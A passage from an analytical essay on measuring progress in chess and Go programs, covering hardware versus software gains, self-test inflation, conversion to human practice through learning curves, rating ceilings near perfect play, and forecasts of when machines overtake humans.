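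Over a longer period, the choice of unit matters more. Hippke also ran Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the mid-1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. In 1,911 games Rebel had 18 draws and no wins, which puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3630, so Rebel's was 2689. On a 1990s computer with a 90 MHz Pentium processor, Rebel's rating had been 2415. About 200 times the computing power had raised it by 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215 points between 2415 and Stockfish's 3630.

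Hardware's share of the progress nearly doubles when measured in computing power. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 1/800 as many positions, so the better software was worth an 800-fold increase in computing power, or 9.6 doublings. Hardware contributed a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings, which is 44% of the total.

The two answers differ because the programs gained such different amounts from extra computing power. Rebel gained only 36 points per doubling, while Stockfish gained 98, building its 941-point lead over 9.6 doublings. This looks like the adaptation that Christiano wanted to measure. But some of the difference may come from the ratings. Rebel's 2415 is from a 1996 SSDF list, before the association lowered its scale by 100 points, while the 3630 appears to be from another list. Correcting for the SSDF's reduction alone would raise Rebel's gain to 49 points per doubling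 and hardware's share of the Elo to 28%.

Replies to Christiano's post give other signs of adaptation. Hippke found that Leela, a chess program based on a neural network, gains slightly more than conventional programs from large amounts of computing power but does worse with small amounts. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo can hold a rank of 5 dan on an online Go server using one processor core and a single trial per move, a level that older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. Perhaps no amount of hardware would let those programs match it. But KataGo's network also took a great deal of computing power to train, so part of its advantage on a single core comes from the hardware used in training.

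The right way to divide progress between hardware and software depends on the question. Rebel's gain on modern hardware is the relevant measure of what would have happened if programmers had stopped work in 1996. To estimate what would have happened if computers had stopped improving, we need to run a modern program on an old machine. Stockfish 8 lost about 400 points when Hippke cut its computing power to the level of a 1997 home computer, more than Rebel gained on modern hardware. Grace suggests that for predicting whether self-improving software would speed up, the best unit is probably the one in which we measure the inputs, which favours counting doublings.

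### Inflation in self-tests

The rating gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is two thirds larger in the developers' own tests than on the public CCRL list. The developers add up results between successive versions of Stockfish, while CCRL has each version play many different opponents. The gaps probably differ because two versions of a program evaluate most positions alike. The newer version finds nearly everything the older one finds, plus a little more, and this small advantage decides unusually many games. An unrelated program has different strengths and weaknesses from both versions, so the improvement is less decisive against it.

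Self-tests inflate the Elo gain and the exponent by the same proportion. If the ratio for Stockfish applied elsewhere, a gain of 100 points per doubling in a self-test would be about 60 against a mixed field, and the exponent would fall from 0.83 to 0.5. The Belle and Houdini matches were self-tests, so their figures are probably too high. Jones's programs also played mostly against closely related ones, which might explain part of the steep slope in Hex.

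The problem doesn't arise everywhere. Neumann and Gros worried that their programs might all use a narrow set of strategies, so they recalculated the Connect Four ratings from games against a program that solves the game exactly. They weakened this program to different degrees by making its moves more or less random. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

Matching two programs by computing power avoids much of the inflation. If one program needs 32 times as much computing power to score 50% against another, their ratings are equal at that point and stay equal if the rating scale is stretched. The factor could differ against other opponents, so Christiano recommended checking such results with a third program.

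## Converting machine strength into human effort

A learning curve plots a person's skill against practice. It can be used to convert a machine's level into an effort-equivalent, the amount of practice a typical learner would need to reach the same level. If people typically need 2,000 hours to reach 1 dan at Go, a program that plays at 1 dan has an effort-equivalent of 2,000 hours.

This measure avoids the dispute over Elo and strength, because players who are equal on one scale are equal on the other. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the human learning curve. Go players often say that each rank takes several times as much practice as the last. In the forum thread *Why does progress stop?*, a player called daniel_the_smith wrote that a 25 kyu beats a 30 kyu by knowing 10 more things, while a 15 kyu beats a 16 kyu by knowing 500 more.

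Suppose the first rank takes 100 hours of practice and each later rank takes twice as long as the one before. The first four ranks then take 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours, for running totals of 100, 300, 700 and 1,500 hours. The total soon roughly doubles with each rank too, so plotting rank against the logarithm of total practice gives nearly a straight line. Researchers can test the logarithmic claim by checking whether real data show this pattern.

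### Go players' own records

Nobody seems to have published a learning curve for Go that follows a large group of players. *Results*, the write-up of a forum poll, charts playing time by rank for nearly 400 players, but concludes that the answers "don't tell us much", partly because the totals include years when players weren't trying to improve. Go servers keep records of ranked games that could be used for a proper study. For now, we mostly have players' accounts of their own progress, which can illustrate the claim but not establish it.

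Jeromie posted a record of his games and ranks in *Rate of improvement for an adult learner (N=1)*. According to a summary in pragmaticleas's thread *How did you get to your current rank?*, he reached 8 kyu after 87 games, then needed 182 more to reach 7 kyu, 56 more to reach 6 kyu and 203 more to reach 5 kyu. The number of games per rank was uneven, but over the three ranks his total grew from 87 to 528, a factor of about 1.8 per rank on average.

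A factor of three per rank is hard to reconcile with other players' reports of reaching 1 dan, which is eight ranks above 8 kyu. Starting from Jeromie's 87 games, that factor would require about 570,000 games. Toge, who posted in the same thread, reached 1 dan in 1,144 games, while also studying books and problems. Numsgil, in *Examining what it took me to get to shodan* ("shodan" is Japanese for 1 dan), needed about 4,700 games over ten years, and at least 5,000 hours. These totals correspond to factors of about 1.4 and 1.6 per rank. This estimate is very rough because it combines different people's records, but over many ranks the factor seems to be well below "several".

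A contributor to *So, what's your asymptote?* plotted another player's rank against the logarithm of games played and jokingly extended the line to 1 dan. The line reached that rank after about a million games, or 57 years of continuous play at half an hour per game. The contributor concluded that the player needed help from stronger players, which would break the logarithmic pattern to some extent. In the same discussion, billywoods objected to someone else's fit of a curve that levels off, arguing that a logarithm or a cubic would have looked just as reasonable.

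Some players' progress doesn't follow a smooth curve. Babelardus, who wrote the summary of Jeromie's games, reported being stuck at around 8 kyu for two years and then gaining about four ranks in a month of serious play and video lectures. DrStraw remembered nearly linear progress up to the middle dan ranks, apart from some long breaks.

### Learning curves in chess

The chess data are much better. Psychologists often start from the power law of practice, a rule about how the time people need for a task falls as they repeat it. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives the formula as

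time = A + B × N^(−C)

where N is the number of attempts, A is the time that performance eventually approaches, and B and C are constants. The first attempts save a lot of time and later ones save less and less.

Howard (2018), in *The Learning Curve for Chess Skill*, fitted a simpler power function to the FIDE ratings of 23 players who had joined the rating list by the age of nine. Between 49 and 1,049 games, their average rating was close to

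rating = 1580 × games^0.069

He also fitted the curve to the first 199 games alone. It predicted an average of 2536 after 1,049 games, and the actual figure was 2549. The method did much worse for Magnus Carlsen, the future world champion, whose early ratings rose almost vertically. It predicted a rating of 3174, but his actual rating was 2853.

A power function is an odd choice for Elo ratings, because the fit depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. A logarithmic curve avoids this problem and describes Howard's average almost equally well. A curve that gains 110 points every time the number of games doubles has the same endpoints as his curve, 2067 and 2553, and stays within about 13 points of it. The study is therefore decent evidence that these players' average rating rose with the logarithm of games played, at least while their games increased about 20-fold.

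Neither curve has an upper limit, but longer playing records suggest that human ratings do. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) averages the ratings of 223 eventual grandmasters who had each played at least 1,200 games. Their average rating rises steeply and then levels off. Players who never got beyond international master, the title below grandmaster, levelled off at a lower rating. Igor Naumkin, a grandmaster who played a record 5,316 rated games, reached a plateau and later declined, whereas the logarithmic curve would have added about 260 points between 1,049 and 5,316 games. Howard suggests that ageing or falling motivation may have caused the decline, and these may also have masked a small benefit from the extra practice.

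Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014), in *Playing off the curve*, compared two formulas that both have a ceiling, using the records of 1,383 German players who started between the ages of 6 and 20 and played in tournaments every year for at least ten years. The formulas are

rating = A − B × T^(−C)

rating = A − B × e^(−C × T)

where T is the number of years and A is the ceiling. Under the second formula, a player covers the same share of the remaining distance every year. With a share of 20%, someone who starts at 1000 and will end up at 1500 gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. Under the first, a power function, the share shrinks, so the player approaches the ceiling much more slowly.

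The second formula fitted the first five years better for 88% of the players and predicted the later years better for 62%. But about two thirds of the players didn't improve as either formula requires, because their largest gains came after the first few years, especially if they had started young. This was partly because young beginners played more tournament games each year as they got older, but their gain per game also rose at first. Gaschler and colleagues suggest an S-shaped curve, in which learners first get better at learning and later run out of things to learn.

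Gaschler and colleagues explain why an average like Howard's can be misleading. If some learners level off early and others late, the average keeps rising long after many have stopped improving. Gaschler and colleagues also cite an earlier reanalysis of practice data, person by person, in which the exponential formula beat the power function in 33 of 40 data sets. A curve with a ceiling therefore seems more realistic for an individual, even if a logarithm works well for a group's average over the middle of its range. Their study didn't test a logarithmic curve, so its results don't directly refute one.

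### Who stays and who improves

Weak players are more likely to quit. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) reports that experts tend to play more games than beginners. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Chess.com players with higher long-term ratings improve faster over their first 50 games. The average rating of everyone who has played a given number of games can therefore rise with that number simply because slow learners have left.

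An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two groups of equal size are rated 1000 after 50 games. One group gains 50 points per doubling of games and the other gains 150, so after 100 games they are rated 1050 and 1150, with an average of 1100. The slower group then quits. After 200 games the remaining players average 1300, so the average has risen 200 points in one doubling, although nobody gained more than 150.

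One remedy is to group players by the total number of games they will go on to play. *Faithfulness-boost effect*, a study of online games, puts players with 8 to 15 games in one group, those with 16 to 31 in the next, and so on, and fits a separate curve to each group. Skill rose as a power of experience in all of them. Gaschler and colleagues also checked for dropout and found that players' gains were not systematically related to how long they stayed. But everyone in their sample had stayed for ten years, so their check left out players who gave up early.

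Even after grouping, the players who stay are not average learners. Howard included only players who had joined the list very young, played at least 1,000 games and gained at least 300 points, so his curve describes unusually successful children. In an analysis of six studies with more than 1,000 chess players, described in The Psychologist, the amount of practice accounted for 34% of the variation in skill. Grandmasters in one of the studies had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours, a 29-fold range. The Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* quotes Guillermo Campitelli, a psychologist and untitled chess player, who says that many people practised much less than he did and became much better.

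Burgoyne and colleagues predicted the ratings of 377 tournament players from their hours of study, instruction and tournament play, with a typical error of 221 points. If doubling practice adds 110 points, as it does on the curve for Howard's players, that error corresponds to a fourfold difference in the amount of practice.

The age at which players start also complicates the conversion. In the German data, players who started at 6 to 9 gained an average of 894 points over ten years, while those who started at 18 to 20 gained 270. But the children played twice as many games and started from a much lower level, and in year 10 they were only about 120 points ahead. *The Role of Practice in Chess* found that after three years of serious play, masters were already stronger than experts, the level below, although both groups had practised for the same amount of time. The masters had started younger.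 Starting age may matter in Go too. The 17 Korean experts in *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts* were about 17 years old and had trained for 12.5 years, so they had typically started before age five.

Counting games also leaves out study. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* followed 44,213 Chess.com players, who spent more than 90% of their time on games. It found that activities resembling deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve a particular skill, were 3.61 times as efficient as playing games. In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of study in their first decade of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. If the share of study rises with skill, a plot against games understates the effort needed to reach the upper levels. If everyone divided their time in the same way, leaving out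 study would only shift a logarithmic curve sideways, without changing its slope.

Most of these biases make high ranks seem to take less effort than they would for a typical learner, who might never reach them. The main exception is time spent playing for fun, which makes ranks seem to take more effort than they would for someone trying to improve.

### A logarithmic learner

Assume that a person's Go rank follows

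rank = a + b × ln(practice)

where a and b are constants, and ranks are numbered so that each is one more than the last. Solving for practice gives

practice = e^((rank − a) / b)

Each further rank multiplies the practice needed by e^(1/b). If a machine gains v ranks a year, its rank after t years is its starting rank plus v × t. Putting that into the second formula gives

effort-equivalent = starting effort-equivalent × e^(v × t / b)

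This is exponential growth at a continuous rate of v/b a year.

Suppose each rank takes people 1.5 times as much total practice as the one before, which makes b about 2.47. (This factor, like the hours and ranks below, is invented.) If a machine gains one rank a year, its effort-equivalent grows by 50% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. If the machine gained two ranks a year, the yearly factor would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The factor would also be 2.25 if the machine gained one rank a year but each rank took people 2.25 times as much total practice as the one before. Effort-equivalent can therefore grow rapidly either because the machine improves quickly or because people need much more practice for each new rank.

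The same calculation for chess, with machines gaining 50 points a year and humans gaining 110 points per doubling of games, gives an effort-equivalent that doubles every 2.2 years. Extrapolating the human curve to 3586, the top rating on the SSDF's final list, gives about 700,000 games, or 1,900 years at one rated game a day. Howard's power function reaches that rating after about 144,000 games. The two curves were within 13 points of each other over the range of the human data, but these estimates differ by a factor of five. No human data can show which estimate is closer, because the highest rating any person has achieved is Carlsen's peak of 2882. Treating SSDF and FIDE ratings as a single scale adds further error.

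### A learner with a ceiling

If human learning levels off at a maximum rank M, a machine that starts at rank R and gains v ranks a year reaches that maximum after (M − R)/v years. As that date approaches, the amount of human practice needed to match the machine goes to infinity.

The table shows an invented case in which a machine starts at 1 dan and gains one rank a year. In all three columns for human practice, the learner needs 2,000 hours to reach 1 dan. The first column has no ceiling, and each rank takes 1.5 times as much practice as the one before. The other two, the slow and quick approaches, have a ceiling at 9 dan. In the slow approach, the learner has to quadruple total practice to halve the remaining distance to 9 dan, which is a power function like the first of Gaschler and colleagues' formulas. In the quick approach, which matches their second formula, every further 6,000 hours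 halves the distance.

| Year | Machine's rank | Hours, no ceiling | Hours, slow approach to ceiling | Hours, quick approach to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 dan | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2 dan | 3,000 | 2,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3 dan | 4,500 | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 4 dan | 6,800 | 5,100 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 5 dan | 10,100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 6 dan | 15,200 | 14,200 | 10,500 |
| 6 | 7 dan | 22,800 | 32,000 | 14,000 |
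| 7 | 8 dan | 34,200 | 128,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 9 dan | 51,300 | infinite | infinite |

Without a ceiling, the effort-equivalent grows exponentially. With the slow approach, it grows superexponentially throughout, and the yearly factor rises from 1.3 to 4 before the final jump to infinity. With the quick approach, the yearly factor falls from 1.6 to 1.3 by year 5 and then starts to rise, so for several years an analyst would think that progress was slowing.

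The machine is the same in every column, and in year 8 it gains one rank as usual. An analyst who assumes a logarithmic learner will call its progress exponential, while one who assumes the slow approach will call it superexponential and predict a singularity. More data about the machine can't settle their disagreement, which is about how people improve with effort.

Human data could in principle settle the question, but only at high ranks, where players are scarce and least typical. Up to year 4, the three columns differ by at most about a third, which is small compared with the 29-fold range in grandmasters' practice.

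The date when the effort-equivalent becomes infinite also depends on who counts as a typical learner. If that learner can't get past 5 dan, the date moves from year 8 to year 4. *About the ranking system* includes one contributor's impression that many players settle in the single-digit kyu ranks. If the typical learner's ceiling were 5 kyu, Handtalk, at about 6 kyu in 1997, would already have been within a rank of an infinite effort-equivalent. Forecasts based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete have the same problem, because they also measure ability in human time.

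### What machines pay

A logarithmic human curve doesn't show what a machine needs to gain its next rank. The machine in the table might gain a rank a year because its developers double its computing power every year, or because they improve its software without changing the hardware. The effort-equivalent is the same in both cases, but the resources required are very different.

There is little reason to expect people and machines to have the same slope. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* compares the 30 to 60 Elo points that chess programs gain from each doubling of hardware with a very rough estimate of 300 points for each doubling of human brain size. Learning curves measure gains from practice, not brain size, but the gap is still a reason not to apply a slope measured in people to programs. Howard's players gained 110 points per doubling of tournament games, which happens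 to fall within the range for machines, from 66 points per doubling of training compute in Connect Four to 150 in Hex. The similarity is weak because games played and computing power are different quantities.

Each new human player also has to work up through the ranks from the beginning. Programmers can build a new version of a program on the old one and copy it to any number of machines. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess within 24 hours of self-play, as Howard notes, though it used thousands of chips. Its training can be counted in hours, games or chips, but none of these converts to a person's hours of study at a fixed rate.

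The human curve can also change over time. Howard thinks computers have helped top players improve and helped people develop expertise faster. If so, a program of fixed strength corresponds to less human effort as people learn to train with better programs. But the number of rated games that players typically need for the grandmaster title has risen steadily, so any reduction in effort doesn't appear in game counts. Tougher competition for the title or more study between games could account for that.

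## Testing for faster-than-exponential growth and for a ceiling

Exponential growth in strength appears as a straight line on a plot of Elo against time, so faster-than-exponential growth would appear as an upward curve. Testing for that curve requires only the programs' ratings, with no assumptions about how people learn.

### The curvature test

The test compares two formulas, where t is the number of years since the record began:

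rating = a + b × t

rating = a + b × t + c × t²

In the second formula, the yearly gain changes by 2c every year. A positive c means that strength grows faster than exponentially, and a negative c means that progress is slowing. The usual way to choose the constants is to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and the formula's values. The second formula can never fit worse than the first, because c can always be zero, so a better fit alone is only weak evidence that growth is speeding up or slowing down.

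One safeguard is a penalty for complexity, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = n × ln(S / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of ratings, S the sum of the squared misses and k the number of constants. A lower value is better, so an extra constant is worth including only if it reduces the first term by more than 2. The other safeguard is to fit both formulas to the earlier years only and see which better predicts the later ratings.

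Even a bend that passes both tests may come from a single step. A new method, a larger budget or a faster test machine can shift the record up to a higher line with the same slope. A smooth curve fitted across such a step bends upwards if the step comes late in the record and downwards if it comes early. The remedy is to include a line with a step in the comparison.

### Chess slowed down

The crudest test splits the SSDF's record of top chess ratings at 2006. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and by about 47 a year from then to July 2020, so there is no upward bend. But the comparison uses only three ratings, and the rates depend on which years are chosen. Ending in 2023 instead lowers the second rate to 40. Moving the split to 2008, just after the big jump, changes the two rates to 67 and 27.

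Fitting all 39 year-end ratings from 1984 to 2023 (1994 is missing) uses more of the evidence. In the table, the typical miss is the root-mean-square error. The date of a step counts as a constant because it was chosen after seeing the data.

| Formula | Constants | Typical miss, Elo points | AIC compared with the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 50 points a year | 2 | 75 | – |
| Smooth bend | 3 | 59 | 17 lower |
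| Step in 2008, same slope on both sides | 4 | 73 | 2 higher |
| Step in 2008, then a new slope | 5 | 43 | 38 lower |

The formula with a smooth bend curves downwards, with its slope falling from 65 points a year in 1984 to 35 in 2023. The best of the four formulas has a slope of 53 points a year until 2007, then a jump of about 130 points, then a slope of 30 points a year. These slopes mean that strength grew by a factor of 1.36 a year until 2007 and 1.19 a year afterwards.

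These scores overstate the evidence because AIC treats the ratings as independent, and they aren't. Deep Rybka 3 alone supplied three year-end ratings in a row.

The curve's bend depends heavily on which ratings are used to fit it. When fitted to the ratings up to 2006, the straight line misses the ratings from 2007 to 2023 by 107 points on average and the curve misses them by 72, but the bend almost disappears without the 1984 rating. When fitted to the ratings up to 2013, the curve is again nearly straight, and both formulas overestimate the next ten years, the line by about 160 points and the curve by about 144. The later slowdown was hard to foresee from the earlier ratings.

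Some of it may come from the SSDF's test machines, which stayed the same for years at a time. Computer Chess Index tests all versions of Stockfish on one type of processor, so the gains it measures come only from software. In its shortest games, Stockfish gained 39 points a year from version 8 to version 11, then 168 points in under eight months with version 12 and its neural network, and 42 a year from there to version 18. In the longest games, it gained 41 points a year before version 12, 90 points with that version, and 25 a year afterward. Both sets of ratings show a step, in which a new method raised the rating abruptly and growth then continued at about the old pace or a slower one.

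In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Ken Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, estimated programs' ratings from the quality of their moves at major events rather than from their results. The program Rybka 3 judged the moves. The estimates rise from 2120 in 1978 to 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997, but only to 2970 for the winner of a 2015 championship. Regan concludes that gains in Elo flatten out over time. The error margins are wide, though, at 490 points for 1978 and 110 for 2015. He also warns that the measure probably loses resolution before 3100, so part of the flattening may come from Rybka 3's limits.

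### Go bends whichever way the end date says

The Go record is too short for a serious fit, but splitting it the same way shows the problem. The split falls at Zen's 5 dan in 2011, and the first period, which starts with Handtalk in 1997, has a slope of 0.7 ranks a year.

| End of the record | Ranks a year after 2011 | Apparent bend |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016, without AlphaGo (7 dan) | 0.4 | Downwards |
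| October 2017, AlphaGo Zero (12.7 dan) | 1.2 | Upwards |
| July 2020, gennan's estimate for the best programs (12 dan) | 0.8 | Almost none |

An analyst would have found acceleration in late 2017 but a straight line with a bump in 2020. The bump is AlphaGo, which advanced in method, hardware and staff at once. Converting the ranks to Elo would add an upward bend to any of these records.

### How draws limit a rating

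A record can also flatten because there is little left to gain, as happened when Jones's Hex programs reached perfect play. In chess, draws bring that limit closer.

Nearly everyone believes that chess is a draw with best play. Suppose a program draws a share d of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. It scores d/2 points per game and its opponent scores 1 − d/2, so the Elo formula gives

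gap to perfect play = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

If d is 90%, the program scores 45% and its opponent 55%. The odds are 1.22 to 1, and the gap is only 35 points.

| Share of games drawn | Program's score | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 798 |
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 382 |
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 191 |
| 9 in 10 | 45% | 35 |

If the program at the bottom of the table halved its losses every year, its rating would rise by 17 points, then 9, then 4. The rating would seem to level off even though losses were falling exponentially.

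If a program can draw some share of its games against every possible opponent, the formula limits how far above it any opponent can be rated, without anyone having to define perfect play. Regan adds that the program may have to vary its moves at random, sometimes choosing slightly inferior ones, so that an opponent can't prepare to exploit a fixed weakness.

In a game without draws, the share of error-free games has the same effect. If a fixed komi rules out ties in Go, one side must have a winning position from the start. A program that alternates colours has that side in half its games. Against a perfect opponent, it wins only if it starts with the winning side and makes no move that gives up the win. If it manages this in a share s of its games with the winning side, it scores s/2 overall, and its rating gap to the perfect opponent is 400 × log10((2 − s) / s).

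Error-free play is harder in Go than in chess. Felten's imaginary chess player, who makes errors on 1% of moves and plays 50 moves a game, gets through about 60% of games without an error and is about 145 points below perfection. A Go player with the same error rate over 120 moves would get through 30% of games without an error and be about 300 points below perfection. Regan also expects a higher ceiling in Go, because its games are longer and have a "hair-trigger difference between win and loss".

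In a game without draws, strength against a fixed opponent seems to have a ceiling, though one too high to matter in practice. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that strength could rise without limit, but Regan argues against this in a blog post from the end of 2014, *The New Chess World Champion*. A player who randomises moves will sometimes play perfectly by luck, and so win some share of games against anyone. For a weak player that share may be extremely small, which puts the ceiling thousands of points away.

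### Estimates of perfect play in chess

Regan's blog post uses draws to estimate the ceiling. If a person rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 against a program, the program's rating couldn't be above about 3600. If the person could draw only one in 500, the limit would be about 4000. Regan also thought the best programs of 2014, rated about 3300, could perhaps draw one game in five against any player, which would put the ceiling under 3700.

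For his third estimate, Regan plotted how much value players of different ratings lost through inferior moves, as measured by a chess program, and extended the line to zero loss. Using Rybka 3's evaluations, the line reached zero at 3570, and adding a second program's evaluations suggested a figure below 3500. He fitted the line to players rated between 2000 and 2700, and acknowledged that a curve might fit better and raise the estimate.

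Forum estimates from computer games are higher. In *Perfect play*, Laskos added up the shrinking gains that the program Komodo got from longer searches and got about 4450 on CCRL's scale. Another contributor collected draw rates between programs rated within 20 points of each other and extended the trend in a straight line to get 4400. A parabola fitted the draw rates better, but Laskos preferred the line because he suspected that the top programs were related to one another, which would inflate their draws. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Frederic Friedel's rough estimate that an essentially unbeatable machine would be rated 4000 on the human scale.

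These figures come from different rating pools, so part of the nearly 1,000-point spread between them isn't real. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 on a tournament organiser's list, but for the same reason, that rating doesn't refute Regan's lower estimates.

It is fairer to check Regan's 3700 within a single rating pool. Komodo 7 topped the SSDF's list at the end of 2014 with 3295. If it could draw one game in five against any opponent, the ceiling on that list would be 382 points higher, or 3677. Joining the SSDF's list to Pohl's puts Stockfish 19 at about 3676. It is more likely that Regan's guess about draws was too generous, or that the joined figure is too high, than that Stockfish 19 is almost perfect. The joined figure includes 94 points that Pohl measured from unbalanced openings, which produce larger rating gaps.

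Players disagree about how far even today's programs are from perfect play. The 2020 forum thread *Perfect chess engine elo ( 32 men TB) can be within 200* suggests that a perfect player could be within 200 points of Stockfish in long games. Brendan Norman replied that Stockfish would lose to such a player 100–0. Under the rating formula, a gap of 200 points means that Stockfish would draw 48% of the games. Nobody can test this, because tables of perfect play cover only positions with a few pieces.

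### How far Go programs are from perfection

In 2020, gennan estimated that the best Go programs were about one rank below perfect play, at 12 dan compared with 13 dan. A perfect player could therefore give a top program a handicap of one or two stones. Half a rank is worth about 7 points, so the program would give away roughly 14 points over a game.

The European Go Federation's 2020 proposal puts the limit slightly lower, at 12 dan, where its formula makes strength infinite. The formula must fail before that point, because occasional error-free games keep the Elo gap finite. It also conflicts with the 12.7 dan calculated for AlphaGo Zero. The remaining distance is one or two stones, but an error of one rank would change it to almost nothing or to two or three stones.

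### Restoring the spread

Near the ceiling, even a clearly stronger player has only a small rating lead. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner's lead is 60 Elo points, although the decisive games alone would imply 391. Top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, has the same problem. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that draws had become so common that the old Elo-based ratings barely reflected differences in strength, which led the game's international federation to commission a new system.

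Program testers usually change the starting position instead. They begin games from openings that give White a clear advantage and have each program play both sides. Pohl tested this in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* with 1,000-game matches between Stockfish 16 and a rival program, Torch 1. The table shows three of these matches, with another program's estimate of White's advantage in pawns.

| Openings | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Stockfish's lead in Elo |
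|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64, 916, 20 | 15 |
| White ahead by about 0.9 | 335, 569, 96 | 85 |
| White ahead by about 1.1 | 430, 329, 241 | 67 |

The same two programs played every match, but the gap between them varied by a factor of more than five. The gap shrank again with the most unbalanced openings because both programs then often won with White, and those wins cancelled out.

Unbalanced openings also put a ceiling on rating leads. In the 27,000 games reported in Pohl's *VLTC Stockfish testing* (2026), White won 36.4% and Black won 0.1%. If Black practically never wins, the best an engine can do is win every game with White and draw every game with Black. This scores 75%, which is a lead of 191 rating points over any one opponent.

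All this makes comparisons over time unreliable. From Stockfish 16 to 18, Pohl measured a gain of 64 points with unbalanced openings, while Computer Chess Index measured between 20 and 44 with balanced ones, depending on the time limit. A series will therefore seem to accelerate if it switches from balanced to unbalanced openings, and to slow down if it keeps the balanced ones. Stockfish's own test system made that switch. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected it to cut the share of draws from around 90% to around 50%.

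Keeping the share of draws constant doesn't solve the problem. Pohl recommends a draw rate of 45% to 60%, and supplies eight sets of openings so that testers can choose more unbalanced ones as programs improve. This is sensible for ranking the programs of one year, but it changes the unit of measurement from year to year. Changing the openings also makes draw rates misleading. In the final of a leading computer championship in 2014, 11 of 64 games were decisive. In the final that ended in January 2025, 53 of 100 were, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). The share rose because the organisers now choose openings that favour one side in the higher leagues.

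Testers also disagree about whether unbalanced openings change the ranking. A contributor to *The trouble with UHO* thought that search improvements would help from any opening, but that a new neural network could help more from one kind of opening than another. Pohl reports no measurable distortion in his tests. Even if he is right about the ranking, the size of the gaps between programs still depends on the openings.

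Tests against people can similarly use a handicap, with the stronger side starting with less material in chess or the weaker side getting extra stones in Go. The tester increases the handicap until the score is even, then reports its size. This allows a comparison with human players even when the machine wins every ordinary game. But playing with a handicap is partly a separate skill. In chess, the side with extra material can trade pieces until the extra piece decides the game. In shogi, or Japanese chess, captured pieces return to the board, so trading doesn't work as well. Regan would have been fairly confident of beating anyone at chess with an extra bishop, yet he lost a shogi game to Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster, who had started without his rook and bishop.

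Odds can show progress over time if the human opponents' strength and the rules stay fixed, but they also have a ceiling. If perfect play in Go is at 13 dan and the human champion is at 10, no program can ever give the champion more than three or four stones.

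## Forecasting when machines overtake people

In both chess and Go, there is room above the human champion, so a ceiling near perfect play matters little when forecasting the date on which machines will overtake people. The simplest forecast needs two numbers:

years until the crossing = gap / slope

The gap is the person's rating minus the machine's, and the slope is the machine's yearly rating gain. If the person is improving too, the forecaster subtracts the person's yearly gain from the slope.

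The date on which a machine overtakes a player is the same on every scale, so Felten and Ord could bet on it without agreeing about what skill is. They would still have to choose a scale to extrapolate on. The invented program that starts at 2400 and gains 50 Elo points a year has 10 tickets in year 0 and 32 in year 4. A straight line through its ratings in those two years correctly predicts that it will catch its 2800-rated opponent in year 8, while a straight line through its ticket counts predicts year 17. Unlike the dispute about skill, a disagreement between such forecasts can be settled by seeing when the machine catches up.

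### Errors in the gap and the slope

If a machine is 300 points behind the champion, give or take 60, and gains 50 points a year, give or take 10, the forecast is that it will catch up in six years. An error of 60 points in the gap moves the date by 60/50, or 1.2 years. An error of 10 points in the slope moves it by roughly a fifth of the six years, also about 1.2. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 1.2² + 1.2², or about 1.7 years.

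The further behind a machine is, the more the error in the slope matters. For a machine 1,000 points behind, the error in the gap still contributes 1.2 years, but the error in the slope contributes about four. For a machine 50 points behind, the error in the gap is larger than the gap itself, so the machine may already be ahead. Errors in the slope also tend to delay the crossing by more than they bring it forward. In the 300-point example, a slope of 40 delays it by 1.5 years, while a slope of 60 brings it forward by only one.

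### Chess

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, starting with a program rated around 800 in 1957 and ending with Rybka, rated 2902, in 2006. Kasparov's peak of 2851 is 2,051 points above that starting level. At the SSDF's average gain of 50 to 54 points a year, programs would have closed that gap in 38 to 41 years, about a decade less than the AI Impacts estimate. Grace reports that L. Stephen Coles calculated a slower rate in 1994, roughly 40 points a year since 1960, which gives 51 years.

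The SSDF's slope is too steep for this purpose because its record begins in 1984. Between the 1957 program and the SSDF's first top rating of 1631, the average gain was only 31 points a year. The starting rating is also doubtful, because AI Impacts found no transparent source for it, and people commonly rate programs of the 1950s and 1960s anywhere from 800 to 1200. At 50 points a year, that range amounts to eight years of progress.

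A better test uses only the ratings a forecaster would have had at the time. The table is based on the SSDF's top rating at three dates and the average slope since 1984.

| End of year | Top rating | Gap to 2851 | Points a year since 1984 | Forecast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 713 | 85 | Mid-1999 |
| 1995 | 2306 | 545 | 61 | Late 2004 |
| 2000 | 2607 | 244 | 61 | End of 2004 |

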